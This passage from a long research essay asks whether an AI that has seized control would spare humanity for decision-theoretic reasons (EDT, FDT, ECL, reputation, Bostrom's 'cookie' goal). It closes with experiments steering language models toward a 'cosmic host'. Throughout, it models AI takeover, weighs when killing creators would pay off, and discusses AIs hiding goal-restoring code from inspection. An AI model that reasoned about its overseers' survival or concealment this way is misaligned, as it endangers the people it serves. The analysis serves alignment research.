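The AI might also learn, by examining its own mind, everything it could have inferred from its choice. Philosophers discuss this with medical examples. In one that Oesterheld takes from Yudkowsky, most people who chew gum die young of throat abscesses, and most who don't chew it survive. But the cause is a gene that both produces abscesses and makes people want gum. Chewing lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene, and from 11% to 8% among those without it. Nearly everyone agrees that you should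 chew. Yet chewing seems to be evidence that you have the gene, so EDT appears to wrongly advise against it.

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that if the gene works by giving people a craving, you can notice whether you have the craving before you decide. Chewing is then no further evidence about the gene, because the craving "screens off" the act from the gene. Philosophers call this the tickle defense, after the feeling that reveals the gene. Eells also applied it to Newcomb's problem and concluded that even a follower of EDT should take both boxes. Isaacs and Levinstein think it is unclear whether the defense works there.

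The Earth AI may be able to inspect itself far better than any person can. Suppose AIs are either mild, sparing their creators 90% of the time, or harsh, sparing them 10% of the time, and the only thing the Earth AI doesn't know is how common each temperament is. If it reads its own code and finds that it is mild, this suggests that mild AIs are common. Sparing its creators then gives it no further evidence, because the act is only evidence of its temperament, which it already knows.

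In that example, though, the AI already knows how mild AIs behave. If it knew it was mild but knew nothing about how mild AIs behave, its choice would still be evidence about other mild AIs, and with a uniform prior the link among them would again be a third. Self-knowledge narrows the class of AIs that the choice is evidence about. It removes the link completely only when the AI knows itself well enough to predict its own choice.

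An AI may be unable to predict its own choice until it has finished deliberating, even if it can read its own code. It can know its goals and all its rules of reasoning without knowing what it will conclude. Other AIs that start from similar premises will probably reach the same conclusion, so reaching its own gives it new evidence about theirs.

Oesterheld thinks this is why cooperation among similar reasoners differs from the gum case. The gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses. There is no such common cause when two agents run the same algorithm. If the algorithm outputs "cooperate" for one agent, it logically must do so for the other.

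### Sparing people for a different reason

Oesterheld adds that even a follower of EDT may be free to chew gum. The people in the study chewed because they felt like it. Someone who refrains after reading the study and applying EDT has a different reason, so their refraining is weak evidence that they lack the gene. Similarly, wet grass is no evidence of rain if you know a sprinkler has been running.

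He generalizes from such cases that if you do something only for reason X, your choice is no evidence about what agents who don't care about X will do.

The rule greatly weakens the case for sparing humanity. Some AIs elsewhere might spare their creators out of affection, and others because they have no use for the planet. If the Earth AI spares people only because this would be good news about observers' estimates, its choice is evidence about AIs that have worked through the same argument, but not about either of these groups.

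How much that matters depends on how finely the observers classify AIs. Suppose one in 100 of the AIs that take over considers the argument, and the Earth AI already knows how the other 99 behave but has a uniform prior for AIs like itself. If observers keep a single estimate for all AIs, the link is one hundredth of 33 points, or a third of a point. If they keep a separate estimate for AIs that reason about distant observers, the link is the full 33 points.

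An observer that simulates takeovers could make this distinction, because it can look inside the simulated AIs and see why they acted. An observer that excavated ruins would have little chance of doing so. The argument is therefore stronger for observers that learn from simulations. But AIs that reason about observers are the ones most likely to suspect that they are in a simulation, so their simulated behavior is the least reliable guide to how they behave unwatched.

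### Whether the estimate depends on the choice

Soares's condition for any arrangement of this kind is that the payoff must depend on the agent's choice. In one of his examples, the predictor Omicron puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another, this time without making a prediction. An agent that follows FDT takes both boxes, because the money doesn't depend on its choice and it would gain nothing by taking only one. Such agents cooperate when that gets them more of what they want, and Soares warns against thinking of them as friendly.

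He makes the same point using a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. An agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against the rock should defect, because the rock "cooperates" whatever the agent does. The exception is a world where most opponents aren't rocks and cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with a rock.

Creators who have lost control of their planet are in much the same position as the rock, because nothing they do depends on how the AI treats them. An AI that follows FDT has a reason to spare them only if enough others respond to how it treats the powerless. Soares doubts that many do.

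A kind-level estimate might seem to fail Soares's condition, since it stays the same whatever the Earth AI does. Soares discusses a similar failure in people deciding whether to release an AI. They might judge correctly that AIs with code of this general sort keep their promises half the time. But if they would release this AI whether or not it was going to keep its promises, it has no reason to keep them. Their decision has to depend on whether this particular AI is a traitor.

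The estimate can still meet the condition if the observers have studied AIs that run the Earth AI's procedure. Suppose 5% of the AIs in their sample run it and face the same choice with the same information. These AIs all spare their creators if the procedure outputs "spare" and kill them if it outputs "kill". The observers' estimate therefore differs by about five percentage points depending on the output, and an AI that follows FDT should count the whole difference. If no AI in the sample runs the procedure, the difference is zero, however closely the sampled AIs resemble the Earth AI statistically.

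It is hard to tell when two programs run the same procedure. Two AIs built by different species will share almost no code, but they might still handle this one question the same way, just as two different makes of pocket calculator both add. Or one might weigh the risk of revolt a little differently and reach the opposite conclusion. Soares acknowledges that the theory still lacks an account of what would follow if a procedure's output were different, so nobody can calculate the 5% figure even in principle.

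Soares also thinks that a superintelligent AI could rule out even a very small chance that its creators' decision to release it depended on its later conduct. By studying their brains and records, it might get the probability below one in 10^24. It can't study observers it will never meet, so it may always be uncertain whether they have modeled anything like it, and a small probability of dependence could then still matter.

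### Whether killing could be the better news

Under EDT, an act's value depends on everything it is evidence for, so killing its creators might have a higher value for an AI than sparing them. Killing them is evidence that the AI is a ruthless and efficient optimizer. If such AIs tend to survive and prosper, it is also evidence that this AI will. Defenders of the argument from reputation therefore think that an AI following EDT could either kill its creators or spare them.

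Screening off largely answers this version. The AI can measure its own efficiency directly, by how fast it solves problems or how well its factories run. Once it knows its efficiency, it learns little more about its prospects from killing people. It can't directly measure how AIs in other galaxies behave, so it may still learn something about them from its choice.

The reversal could also come from a negative correlation, with AIs elsewhere tending to do the opposite of what the Earth AI does. Oesterheld considers this implausible. Learning that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated would normally raise your estimate of how many others cooperate, and you would need a strange theory of minds to lower it.

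There is also a mathematical limit on how much the AIs' choices can oppose one another. Three AIs can't each do the opposite of the other two, because if A differs from B and B differs from C, then A and C agree. Oesterheld generalizes this to a lower bound on the average covariance, a measure of how far two choices vary together. If all the AIs are equally likely to spare their creators, then on average, one AI doing so can lower the expected number of others that do by at most one, but can raise it by as many AIs as there are. Oesterheld notes that the Earth AI might be an exception, but it would need a reason to think so.

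Third, some AIs elsewhere may share the Earth AI's goals. If its decision to kill its creators is evidence that those AIs also kill theirs and take their planets, it is also evidence that the shared goals are better achieved. Unlike the other two considerations, this one still applies, and the theory of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) has to include it.

### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

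The theory comes mainly from Oesterheld's paper and applies the letter game to the whole universe. Suppose your only goal is to reduce suffering, and there is little suffering left where you live. You can produce 1 unit of value for your own goal, or 100 units for agents elsewhere who care about other things, such as art. Somewhere else, an agent who cares only about art lives in a world full of art and suffering, and she faces the reverse choice. If the two of you reason alike, your helping with her goal is evidence that she helps with yours.

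Even weak correlations can matter because there are so many agents. Oesterheld imagines that 99.99% of them don't correlate with you. If a billion are left, and your cooperation is evidence that each is one percentage point more likely to cooperate, you should expect ten million more to do so.

In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Chi and Aldred (2024) speak of "influencing" similar agents who never observe what you do. In their example, 10,000 of a million agents share your values. Each agent can either put $1 toward its own values or spread $3 evenly over everyone's. Your choice makes each agent who shares your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and each of the others 0.1 points more likely. Putting $1 toward your own values then brings them about $21 in total, most of it from like-minded agents who do the same. Spreading $3 over everyone's values brings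 yours about $30, nearly all of it from agents with different values.

Halving all the correlations would barely change the comparison, as long as there are enough agents. The ratio between the two correlations matters much more. In this example, keeping the dollar becomes better once the correlation with agents who have different values falls below about a third of the correlation with those who share yours. The ratio may be unfavorable for the Earth AI, because the AIs that reason most like it may also have the most similar goals, and they would all be giving up planets together.

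*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gets a similar result from a general model. With very many players, what a player does for itself in its own universe hardly matters. A type of player gains from a compromise if what it expects other types to contribute exceeds what players of its own type give up, each weighted by how common it believes those players to be. A player that is certain everyone is of its own type can't gain this way, because it has nobody to trade with.

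The model also includes outsiders, players who don't reason this way. Treutlein assumes that their actions are independent of the cooperators' actions, and gives each type less weight the larger its share of outsiders. Even a large majority of outsiders doesn't necessarily prevent cooperation if the population is big enough. But if AIs with the Earth AI's goals were likely to be cooperators and those with other goals were not, the Earth AI's choice would mostly be evidence about AIs that have nothing different to offer.

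Treutlein describes stable outcomes using the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium. In a dependency equilibrium, each player's action has the best expected result given what that action implies about the others' actions, whereas an ordinary equilibrium takes the others' actions as fixed. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium but not an ordinary one. Treutlein proves that any arrangement at least as good for everyone as an ordinary equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, and that if the players' actions are independent, every dependency equilibrium is an ordinary one.

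These results show that a universe in which all AIs spare their creators could be stable if the AIs' choices are suitably correlated and all the AIs benefit. But every ordinary equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so a universe in which all AIs kill their creators can be just as stable. AIs would still need some reason to expect the first outcome instead of the second.

Under ECL, the Earth AI's choice is direct evidence that other agents are making similar choices that benefit it, so it doesn't depend on observers' estimates, and nobody has to simulate it or dig up ruins. This removes the first and last steps of the argument. But the cooperating agents have to want the creators spared, and Oesterheld argues that helping an agent brings this kind of benefit only if that agent also cooperates in this way.

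However, the recipients don't have to be able to return the favor. A may help B, who can do nothing for A, because helping B is evidence that C, who can help A, will do so. An AI could therefore have a reason to spare powerless creators if they would have cooperated on the same grounds. On this view, a species that took the idea seriously before it lost control would have a better claim to being spared than one that never considered it.

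Finnveden suggests in *Implications of ECL* that it could be valuable to build AI that has certain desirable inclinations even if it ends up with the wrong values, but finds it hard to tell which changes would do more good than harm. One candidate, listed in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, is to make such an AI sympathetic to ECL. Finnveden tentatively estimates that cooperation with distant evolved aliens makes interventions that benefit distant civilizations 1.5 to 10 times as important. The field remains small, and the *Overview* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which did some of the early work, lists papers but adds that ECL is not currently one of the group's research priorities.

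### The dispute with causal theorists

All of this is irrelevant if CDT is correct. Oesterheld, who rejects CDT, reports that in a survey of professional philosophers published in 2014, about 30% favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% favored taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favor both.

Isaacs and Levinstein argue against EDT without relying on Newcomb's problem. In their example, kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. They put him in a cell and show him a colored light in each of two rounds. The light is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails, and green 90% of the time if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always decides the same way when he sees red.

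John now sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, the probability of torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, this might be the second round and the light might be red only because he paid in the first, so it is weaker evidence of tails. In the version that Isaacs and Levinstein calculate in full, the probability falls to about 87%, so John should pay under EDT. But paying has no effect on the coin, and people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't. Paying lowers the probability after a red light only by making red lights more common. Under both CDT and FDT, he should keep his dollar.

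John's case doesn't show that the Earth AI would be foolish to spare its creators, because the AI wouldn't be tampering with a signal. But it weakens one popular defense of EDT, that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem tend to leave with a million dollars. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the same reasoning counts against EDT in John's case, since those who pay end up poorer by the amount they paid.

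That defense has a further weakness for kind-level estimates. Suppose observers are generous to AIs of the Earth AI's kind if most of them spare their creators, and otherwise give them nothing. Within any one universe, observers treat all these AIs alike, and the ones that killed their creators have an extra planet. An AI that spares its creators can expect to do better only because it is more likely to be in a universe where most others do the same. In Newcomb's problem, a bystander could watch the people who took one box leave richer, but here nobody in any universe could see the AIs that spared their creators end up with more than the ones that didn't.

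CDT has difficulties of its own. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) describes two choices. In the first, you think a certain deterministic theory of physics is probably true, and you want only to say what is true. You can endorse the theory by raising your hand, or deny it by keeping your hand down. It seems obvious that you should raise your hand.

In the second, you strongly want the state of the world in 1900, together with the theory's laws, to imply that you raise your hand now. You also slightly prefer to keep your hand down. Whether the implication holds is a fact about the past, which you can't change, so by the reasoning that leads causal theorists to take both boxes, you should keep your hand down.

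Elga proves that no theory can give both answers if it values each option by supposing that you take it and averaging over what might then be the case. Most versions of CDT and EDT work this way. The proof is short:

- For the first answer, the theory of physics must be more likely to be true, supposing you raise your hand, than it is to be false, supposing you don't.
- For the second answer, however much you care about the fact about 1900, that fact must be at least as likely supposing you keep your hand down as supposing you raise it.
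- If you raise your hand and the theory is true, the fact about 1900 must hold. If you keep your hand down, the fact can hold only if the theory is false.
- So the theory's being true, supposing you raise your hand, is no more likely than its being false, supposing you don't. This contradicts the first requirement.

Elga remains attracted to CDT and doesn't choose between the possible solutions, which include giving up one of the answers and finding a new kind of theory.

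The problem may be less unusual for an AI than for a person. An AI that runs as a deterministic program knows that its code and inputs determine what it will do. To compare sparing its creators with killing them, it has to suppose at least one thing that its code and inputs rule out. If the same code is running with the same inputs in another galaxy, an AI that follows causal decision theory has to hold the other program's output fixed while supposing that its own is different, even though the two can't differ. This objection to causal decision theory is strongest for exact copies, but the AIs in an observer's sample are very unlikely to be copies of the Earth AI.

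## Whether the observers' response would give the AI a reason to spare its creators

Even a strong evidential link gives the AI no reason to spare its creators unless the observers' response affects something the AI values. The AI or its probes may eventually meet aliens, who will decide whether to trade with it or fight it. Observers it never meets may also choose whether to make things it wants in galaxies it can't reach.

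### Meeting aliens who missed the takeover

The aliens might meet the AI hundreds of millions of years after the takeover. They will have seen nothing of what happened on Earth and will have little reason to believe the AI's account. But they may know, from simulations or from cases closer to them, that about three in ten AIs of this kind spare their creators, and they can use that figure to decide how to treat this one.

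Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine AIs from different civilizations forming coalitions and fighting over the universe's resources. They suggest that an AI on Earth might foresee such meetings and realize that future peers would infer what it wants from how it treated life here. But aliens who didn't see the takeover can't make that inference, so the prospect of meeting them gives an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) no reason to spare its creators, even though the meeting would be an ordinary causal event.

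An AI that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) might have a reason to spare its creators, but AIs that share a reputation can free ride on each other. Suppose 1,000 AIs share a reputation, and each can gain one planet by killing its creators. Aliens later offer each AI trade worth ten planets multiplied by the share of the thousand that spared their creators. Each AI ends up with ten planets if all of them spare their creators, and one if all of them kill. But an AI that kills while the other 999 spare gets 9.99 planets from trade and keeps the extra one. By sparing its creators, an AI on Earth would gain only a hundredth of a planet in trade even if the aliens counted every case, and nothing if they never learned about Earth.

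With these payoffs, EDT favors an AI sparing its creators only if doing so raises the share it should expect by more than ten percentage points. Under the proportion rule with a uniform prior, an AI that knew of six other cases should spare its creators, but one that knew of eight should not. An AI can free ride, by killing its creators while the others spare theirs, unless every AI in the class decides the same way.

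Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar problem in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A working used car is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one is worth nothing. If you can't tell them apart, you should pay $8,000 only if more than 80% of the cars on offer work. Dishonest sellers therefore drive away honest sellers' customers. An honest seller can let a mechanic inspect the car, and an AI that meets aliens might be able to do something similar.

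### Inspecting the AI's mind

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could inspect each other's minds, partly because of research at their institute on programs that can read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two versions of FairBot cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different programming languages. Two AIs could instead build a third that both trust and hand over power to it in small steps.

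If an AI can prove that it will keep an agreement, aliens may not care what it did to its creators. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that keeps its word only to those who can check, like a car dealer who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. Such an AI could exterminate a species that couldn't inspect it and still keep its agreements with those who could.

Miller and colleagues give another reason to think reputation may matter less to AIs than to people. An AI that has ruined its reputation could rewrite its own goals to make itself trustworthy and let others verify the change. They also argue that if many AIs competed fiercely enough, the survivors would end up with almost the same goals, because each would keep giving up some of its original goals to become a more attractive ally. An AI's actions just after its takeover would then be weak evidence of how it behaves now.

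Defenders of the argument from reputation think mutual inspection is too risky. They add that if AIs commonly fail to share their creators' values, the Earth AI should suspect that the alien AI is also misaligned and may be good at hiding it. Living, flourishing creators would be evidence of an AI's restraint, and the AI would not have to expose anything to provide it. Miller and colleagues lend some support to this suspicion by pointing out that an AI could hide a program near its code that later restores its old goals, and might not even remember doing so. But they also suggest a safer kind of inspection, in which AIs submit their code to a program that reveals only their goals.

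The reply works better for aliens who can see the surviving creators than for aliens who have only an estimate of how often such AIs spare their creators. But the estimate could still matter if inspection is unreliable. Suppose the aliens regard AIs that spared their creators as safe partners and AIs that killed them as unsafe, and that inspection passes 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. If 20% of such AIs spare their creators, one that passes is 69% likely to be safe. If 40% do, it is 86% likely to be safe. If inspection is right 99.9% of the time, these figures become 99.6% and 99.85%, so the estimate hardly matters. A shared reputation is therefore most useful between strangers who can't inspect each other reliably, and very advanced civilizations might not have that problem.

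### Making things the AI wants elsewhere

Observers that never meet the AI can influence it only if it cares about what happens in places it can't reach. Bostrom points out in his 2014 paper that even a paperclip maximizer might not care, because it might value only the paperclips it makes itself or disregard possibilities that seem far-fetched.

Bostrom's solution was for programmers to give the AI a second goal that other AIs could satisfy using almost no resources. The AI would want as many alien AIs as possible to make a "cookie", which might be a particular one-megabyte file. It couldn't make cookies in their territory, but they could offer to make them in return for some influence over what it did at home. Friendly alien AIs could use that influence to help the people on Earth. Bostrom wanted a file that another species at humanity's level would be unlikely to discover but that a superintelligence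 could guess. The superintelligence wouldn't have to guess right the first time, since it could easily make a septillion different files.

Let U₁ measure how well the AI achieves its main goal, such as making paperclips, and let U₂ be the fraction of independently created alien AIs that have made a cookie. Leaving out a negligible term, and assuming that U₁ is positive, the AI maximizes

U₁ × (1 + γU₂)

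where γ sets the importance of cookies. Bostrom supposes that the AI controls 10^11 galaxies and that γ is 0.1. He calculates that it would give up as many as 10^9 galaxies to persuade 1% of alien AIs to make a cookie. He then assumes that the alien AIs capture only 1% of this, that only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry only 1% of the weight in their decisions. That still leaves 1,000 galaxies for humanity.

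The formula gives a smaller number than Bostrom's figure, which would require γ to be 1. Raising U₂ from 0 to 0.01 multiplies the AI's utility by 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.001, so it would give up only about a thousandth of its galaxies, or 10^8. Humanity would get 100 galaxies, which is still far more than people need to survive. The stronger assumption is that programmers who failed to give the AI the right main goal would succeed in giving it this second one.

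Without that second goal, observers would have to supply whatever the AI already wants, which could take far more resources than the megabyte a cookie takes up. If the AI wants a planet's worth of paperclips, for example, observers would have to use a whole planet to make them.

The free-riding problem also changes when several AIs share a goal. If 1,000 AIs all want there to be as many paperclips as possible anywhere, none of them gains by leaving the others to spare their creators, because each counts a planet lost by another as its own loss. But evidence that the others will also spare their creators is then evidence that the group will lose up to 1,000 planets, so observers would have to offer the whole group more than it would lose.

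### Why observers might care

The observers with the clearest motive to give an AI a reason to spare its creators are species that kept control of their own AIs and may remember fearing they would lose it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, guesses that evolved species will control about half of all resources and will care a great deal about not being exterminated. He thinks they could still have enough to prevent the worst killing if they controlled only a thousandth.

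Such species could see their payments as premiums for an insurance pool like the one described earlier, in which successful civilizations help the rest. Soares objects that more competent civilizations have no reason to insure humanity if it is visibly failing, just as nobody wants to share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a tumor. Greenblatt answers that the smoker could have joined at age ten, and that civilizations should likewise reason as they would have before they knew their prospects. This answer relies on the updateless reasoning described in the previous section. Soares suspects that competent civilizations would find better deals.

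Gratitude and fear may also fade. One commenter on Matolcsi's post compared a promise to reward AIs in the far future to a child's promise to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would honor the promise if it involved only one hundred-millionth of the fortune. The commenter thought the comparison misleading, because people soon run out of important uses for money, while a future civilization might find every additional galaxy as valuable as the last.

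Observers might instead enforce a general norm that the strong should spare the weak. Any civilization that could one day meet a stronger one would benefit from it, but the strongest civilizations would benefit least and have to do most of the enforcing.

Another commenter reasoned that if an AI should spare people because their counterparts elsewhere may have become powerful, then people should be kind to crows and elephants, whose counterparts may also have built great civilizations. Matolcsi accepts that this is a small extra reason to treat animals well. But he doubts that a civilization descended from crows would care much about ordinary crows elsewhere, just as people don't care much more about baboons than about hippos. Some members of a future human civilization, by contrast, might have lived through the arrival of AI and remember wishing that someone would protect their families.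 If that is the main motive, an AI that spares its creators would be rewarded by species that were once in danger from AI themselves, not by civilizations in general.

Compassion is a simpler motive, and Soares takes it more seriously than any agreement. He suggests that aliens might buy stored copies of people from the AI, and kind aliens could then give the copies somewhere to live. But this would reward the AI for storing people, which takes far fewer resources than leaving them alive and free on Earth. To protect the people themselves, aliens would have to offer considerably more for living creators than for stored copies, and the AI would have to expect this when it took over.

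### Who would pay, and how much they would have

Soares also asks why anyone would spend resources on humanity when they could want so many other things, such as giant gold obelisks. An AI in another branch of reality might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the Earth AI will turn its last planet into staples. Matolcsi thinks people would usually outbid such an AI. An AI that wants staples and doesn't care where they are has no reason to give up two planets for one, but people who care about Earth's inhabitants in particular may be willing to give up ten.

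That willingness is unusual, however. A civilization that only wanted as many happy lives as possible would use the ten planets itself. Soares thinks that friendly civilizations will mostly do good in places they already control, where it takes the fewest resources. He also guesses that one large flourishing universe is more than twice as good as two small ones. Matolcsi agrees that the trade is a bad deal for someone who only adds up well-being. He expects people with more ordinary moral views to provide the resources from their own share of the universe.

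The survivors may also be too few. Soares imagines a case in which humanity survives only if 75 quantum events, each with even odds, all turn out well. In the many-worlds interpretation, the surviving branches would make up about one part in 4 × 10^22 of the total. He estimates that the survivors would struggle to buy one star for each lost branch even if they spent everything they had.

Soares puts a star system at about 10^-24 of the resources reachable from Earth. Matolcsi, using figures from Toby Ord, takes three galaxies to be one five-billionth of the reachable universe, which implies about 15 billion galaxies. If each has 100 billion stars, there are 1.5 × 10^21 star systems, and one of them is about 7 × 10^-22 of the total. That is roughly 700 times Soares's figure, but it changes his argument very little. The survivors would still not have enough stars to give one for each lost branch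 once survival required about 70 lucky events.

The main dispute is whether survival is anywhere near that unlikely. Matolcsi says the relevant measure is how often civilizations roughly like humanity succeed, perhaps starting from 200 years ago, rather than how often humanity succeeds from its present position. Greenblatt adds that whether a particular person, such as Soares, is born depends on tiny chance events. If Soares's existence lowers the risk of an AI takeover by even one in ten billion, then changing a few such events decades ago would change the outcome in at least that share of branches. One in ten billion is more than a trillion times the chance of 75 coin tosses all landing heads.

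Soares agreed that 75 lucky events would very likely be enough if they could start 50 years ago, but he thinks they would very likely not be enough for people who can already hear the AI's factories approaching. An earlier start adds survivors, but those survivors will feel less attached to the people who died and will have many more lost populations to help.

A pool that included other species would depend less on humanity's luck. Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of the civilizations that seem about as competent as humanity will lose control of their AIs. In Soares's round-number summary of the proposal, one civilization in 1,000 survives and spends a millionth of its resources on the others, and distance, transaction costs and competing offers reduce the value by another factor of 1,000. Each lost civilization then receives 10^-12 of a universe. On the corrected figures,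 that is 1.5 billion star systems.

### The break-even calculation

Sparing its creators is worthwhile for the AI if P × R is greater than C, where P is the combined strength of the links, R is the value of the observers' response, and C is what the AI gives up by sparing them.

Suppose each of the four links has a strength of 1/1,000. Three of these are the chances that observers exist and care, that their estimate is accurate, and that their response affects something the AI values. The fourth is how much the AI's own choice to spare its creators raises the chance of a favorable response, and 1/1,000 is about right for an AI that already knows of 1,000 other cases. Multiplying them gives P = 10^-12. If the response is worth as much as everything the AI can reach, the AI should be willing to give up to 10^-12 of its reachable resources. The table compares this limit with what sparing people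 might require.

| What the AI gives up | Share of reachable resources | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One star system | 7 × 10^-22 | 1.5 billion times smaller |
| One month's delay | 1.7 × 10^-11 | 17 times larger |
| One year's delay | 2 × 10^-10 | 200 times larger |
| One year's delay with alien rivals expanding | up to 10^-8 | up to 10,000 times larger |

An AI that would lose only a planet or a star by sparing its creators should therefore spare them, even if it thinks the whole argument is almost certainly wrong. But if sparing them would delay it, it should do so only if the delay is less than two days, or possibly less than an hour if it has rivals. It is also very generous to assume that the response is worth everything in reach. If the response is worth one ten-millionth of that, the AI should still be willing to give up 150 star systems, but it should accept a delay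 of only about a sixtieth of a second.

Delay also limits what the survivors could trade for. If only one branch in ten billion survives, the survivors' entire resources amount to 10^-10 of a universe for each lost branch. That would compensate the AI for giving up 150 billion star systems, but for only half a year of delay.

Sparing people might delay the AI. Matolcsi would be surprised if the delay were more than a year, and a cautious AI might lose no time. One commenter on his post doubts this, arguing that an AI that can't use all of Earth as a factory starts from a worse position and gives people time to build a rival. Greenblatt estimates that getting the AI to spare people would require giving it between a billionth and a ten-millionth of all resources, and much more if the aim is to change how it takes over. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists several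 cases in which the AI might not spare people even if doing so would ordinarily require little from it. The AI might be very impatient, or several AIs might be locked in an industrial race in which any that protected people would fall far behind. It might also make a mistake, or have little capacity to pursue small gains.

The problem is worse because the AI gives up the most by protecting people during the takeover and just afterwards, when it is least able to predict what distant civilizations will do. Greenblatt points out that if those civilizations know the AI's early actions don't depend on what they do, they have no reason to reward those actions.

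Observers who prefer that the AI kill its creators would reduce P. They might want ruthless allies, or be AIs that killed their own creators and don't want others to treat this as a crime. If favorable responses contribute 10^-12 to P and hostile ones subtract 9 × 10^-13, only 10^-13 remains, and the AI should give up a tenth as much to spare its creators. If hostile responses are even slightly more likely than favorable ones, the AI has a reason to kill its creators instead. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities to within 10%, so an AI might not know whether the observers' response gives it a reason to spare its creators or to kill them.

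The AI might also refuse to act on very small probabilities. In the swindle philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", someone demands a small payment and threatens an enormous harm that is almost certainly imaginary. Miller and colleagues give 10^-12 as an example of a probability at which such a threat could still work. They suggest that an AI might alter its goals to make itself immune. If it did this by ignoring all very small probabilities, it would also ignore distant observers.

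Multiplying the four probabilities is correct only if each is conditional on the earlier links holding, because the links may well depend on one another. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that advanced civilizations everywhere share a norm of sparing their creators, and that all four links are certain to hold if they do. P is then at least 1/1,000 instead of 10^-12, and the AI could accept a delay of five million years, or at least 100,000 years if it had rivals. Dependence can also weaken the AI's reason to spare its creators. If AIs are simple enough for observers to predict accurately, the Earth AI can probably predict other AIs too, and it will then learn almost nothing from its own choice about what they do.

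## How current AI models respond to this kind of reasoning

The break-even calculation matters only if an AI is willing to act on evidence about observers it can't affect. No experiment appears to have presented the whole argument to an AI and asked whether it would spare its creators. A few experiments have tested parts of the argument on language models, mainly which theory of rational choice the models favor and whether they would defer to a cosmic host.

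### Steering models toward a cosmic host

*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, posted in March 2026, tested whether a constitution, as developers call a written statement of values for a model, could make models give weight to a cosmic host's preferences. The project started with 37 clauses modeled on an early constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. According to its website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, six imaginary delegates then helped revise them. Five represented ethical outlooks such as Kantianism and virtue ethics, and the sixth represented the host. Claude models did most of the writing. One finished constitution expressed 10% credence in a cosmic host, and another 90%.

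Models read one of these texts, or none, and then responded to 30 scenarios that language models had written based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. Each scenario had one answer that put human welfare first, one that put reducing suffering first, and one that followed the host's norms, whatever they were. Most models completed the set three times.

Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the host-aligned answer 18% of the time. The 90% text raised this by 17 percentage points, and the 10% text lowered it by 15. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 7% and rose by only 3 points with the 90% text. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 shifted away from the host-aligned answer.

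Another text left out aliens and simulations and kept only the decision-theory instruction to choose as if setting a policy for all similar agents. It moved Gemini 3 Pro by 25 points, more than the full text did. The study concludes that Gemini was responding to the decision theory and not just to talk of aliens.

That conclusion is shaky. With 30 scenarios, each is worth 3.3 points, so Opus 4.6's rise is about one scenario and the gap between Gemini's two results is two or three. Unlike the shorter text, the full text also had a rule that preventing severe suffering comes before everything else. The study found at least four scenarios that were especially sensitive to this rule, so it could explain the whole gap. A better control, which the study suggests, would be a text of the same length and structure whose decision theory makes no sense. If that text changed Gemini's result just as much,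 the decision theory wasn't responsible.

The best sign that models were reasoning about the text comes from the "Empathy Engine" scenario, which involves trillions of suffering simulated beings. Several models gave the host-aligned answer without a constitution, but switched to reducing suffering after reading the 90% text, and cited its rule. The Chinese model Qwen3 switched only in the version that reasons at length before answering. That version argued that agents who tolerated such suffering would destroy the basis for cosmic cooperation. This is a sensible way to reconcile two parts of the text that are in tension, but the evidence comes from only one scenario.

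Models were also better at criticizing the idea than defending it. In a long conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy told to be slightly more sympathetic to the cosmic host had essentially conceded after 22 to 24 turns.

These results don't measure whether a model is willing to spare anyone. In the scenarios, the host-aligned answer competes with the one that puts human welfare first, so a model that shifts toward the former may be shifting away from the latter. Deference to a host protects an AI's creators only if the AI also believes the host wants them spared.

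### Questions about Newcomb-like problems

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions, now called DTBench, about problems like Newcomb's, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts 407 questions with correct answers, such as what causal decision theory (CDT) recommends in a given case. Another 130 have no correct answer and measure whether the model's own view is closer to CDT or to evidential decision theory (EDT).

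The steering study used 81 of the attitude questions to test whether its 90% text changed how models reason about choices. The text moved Gemini 3 Pro toward EDT by 29 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 12 and GPT-5.1 by 6. The table compares these shifts with the changes in the scenarios and also includes a small open model, OLMo 3.1.

| Model | Host-aligned answers | Answers favoring EDT |
|---|---|---|
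| Gemini 3 Pro | up 17 points | up 29 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | up 4 points | up 12 points |
| GPT-5.1 | down | up 6 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | up 7 points | down |

Models' attitudes toward EDT and toward the host don't reliably move together. GPT-5.1 became more favorable to EDT and less favorable to the host, while OLMo did the reverse, so accepting the evidential argument probably wasn't why OLMo followed the host. The shifts toward EDT also partly measure obedience, since the text itself argues for that kind of reasoning.

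### Later models

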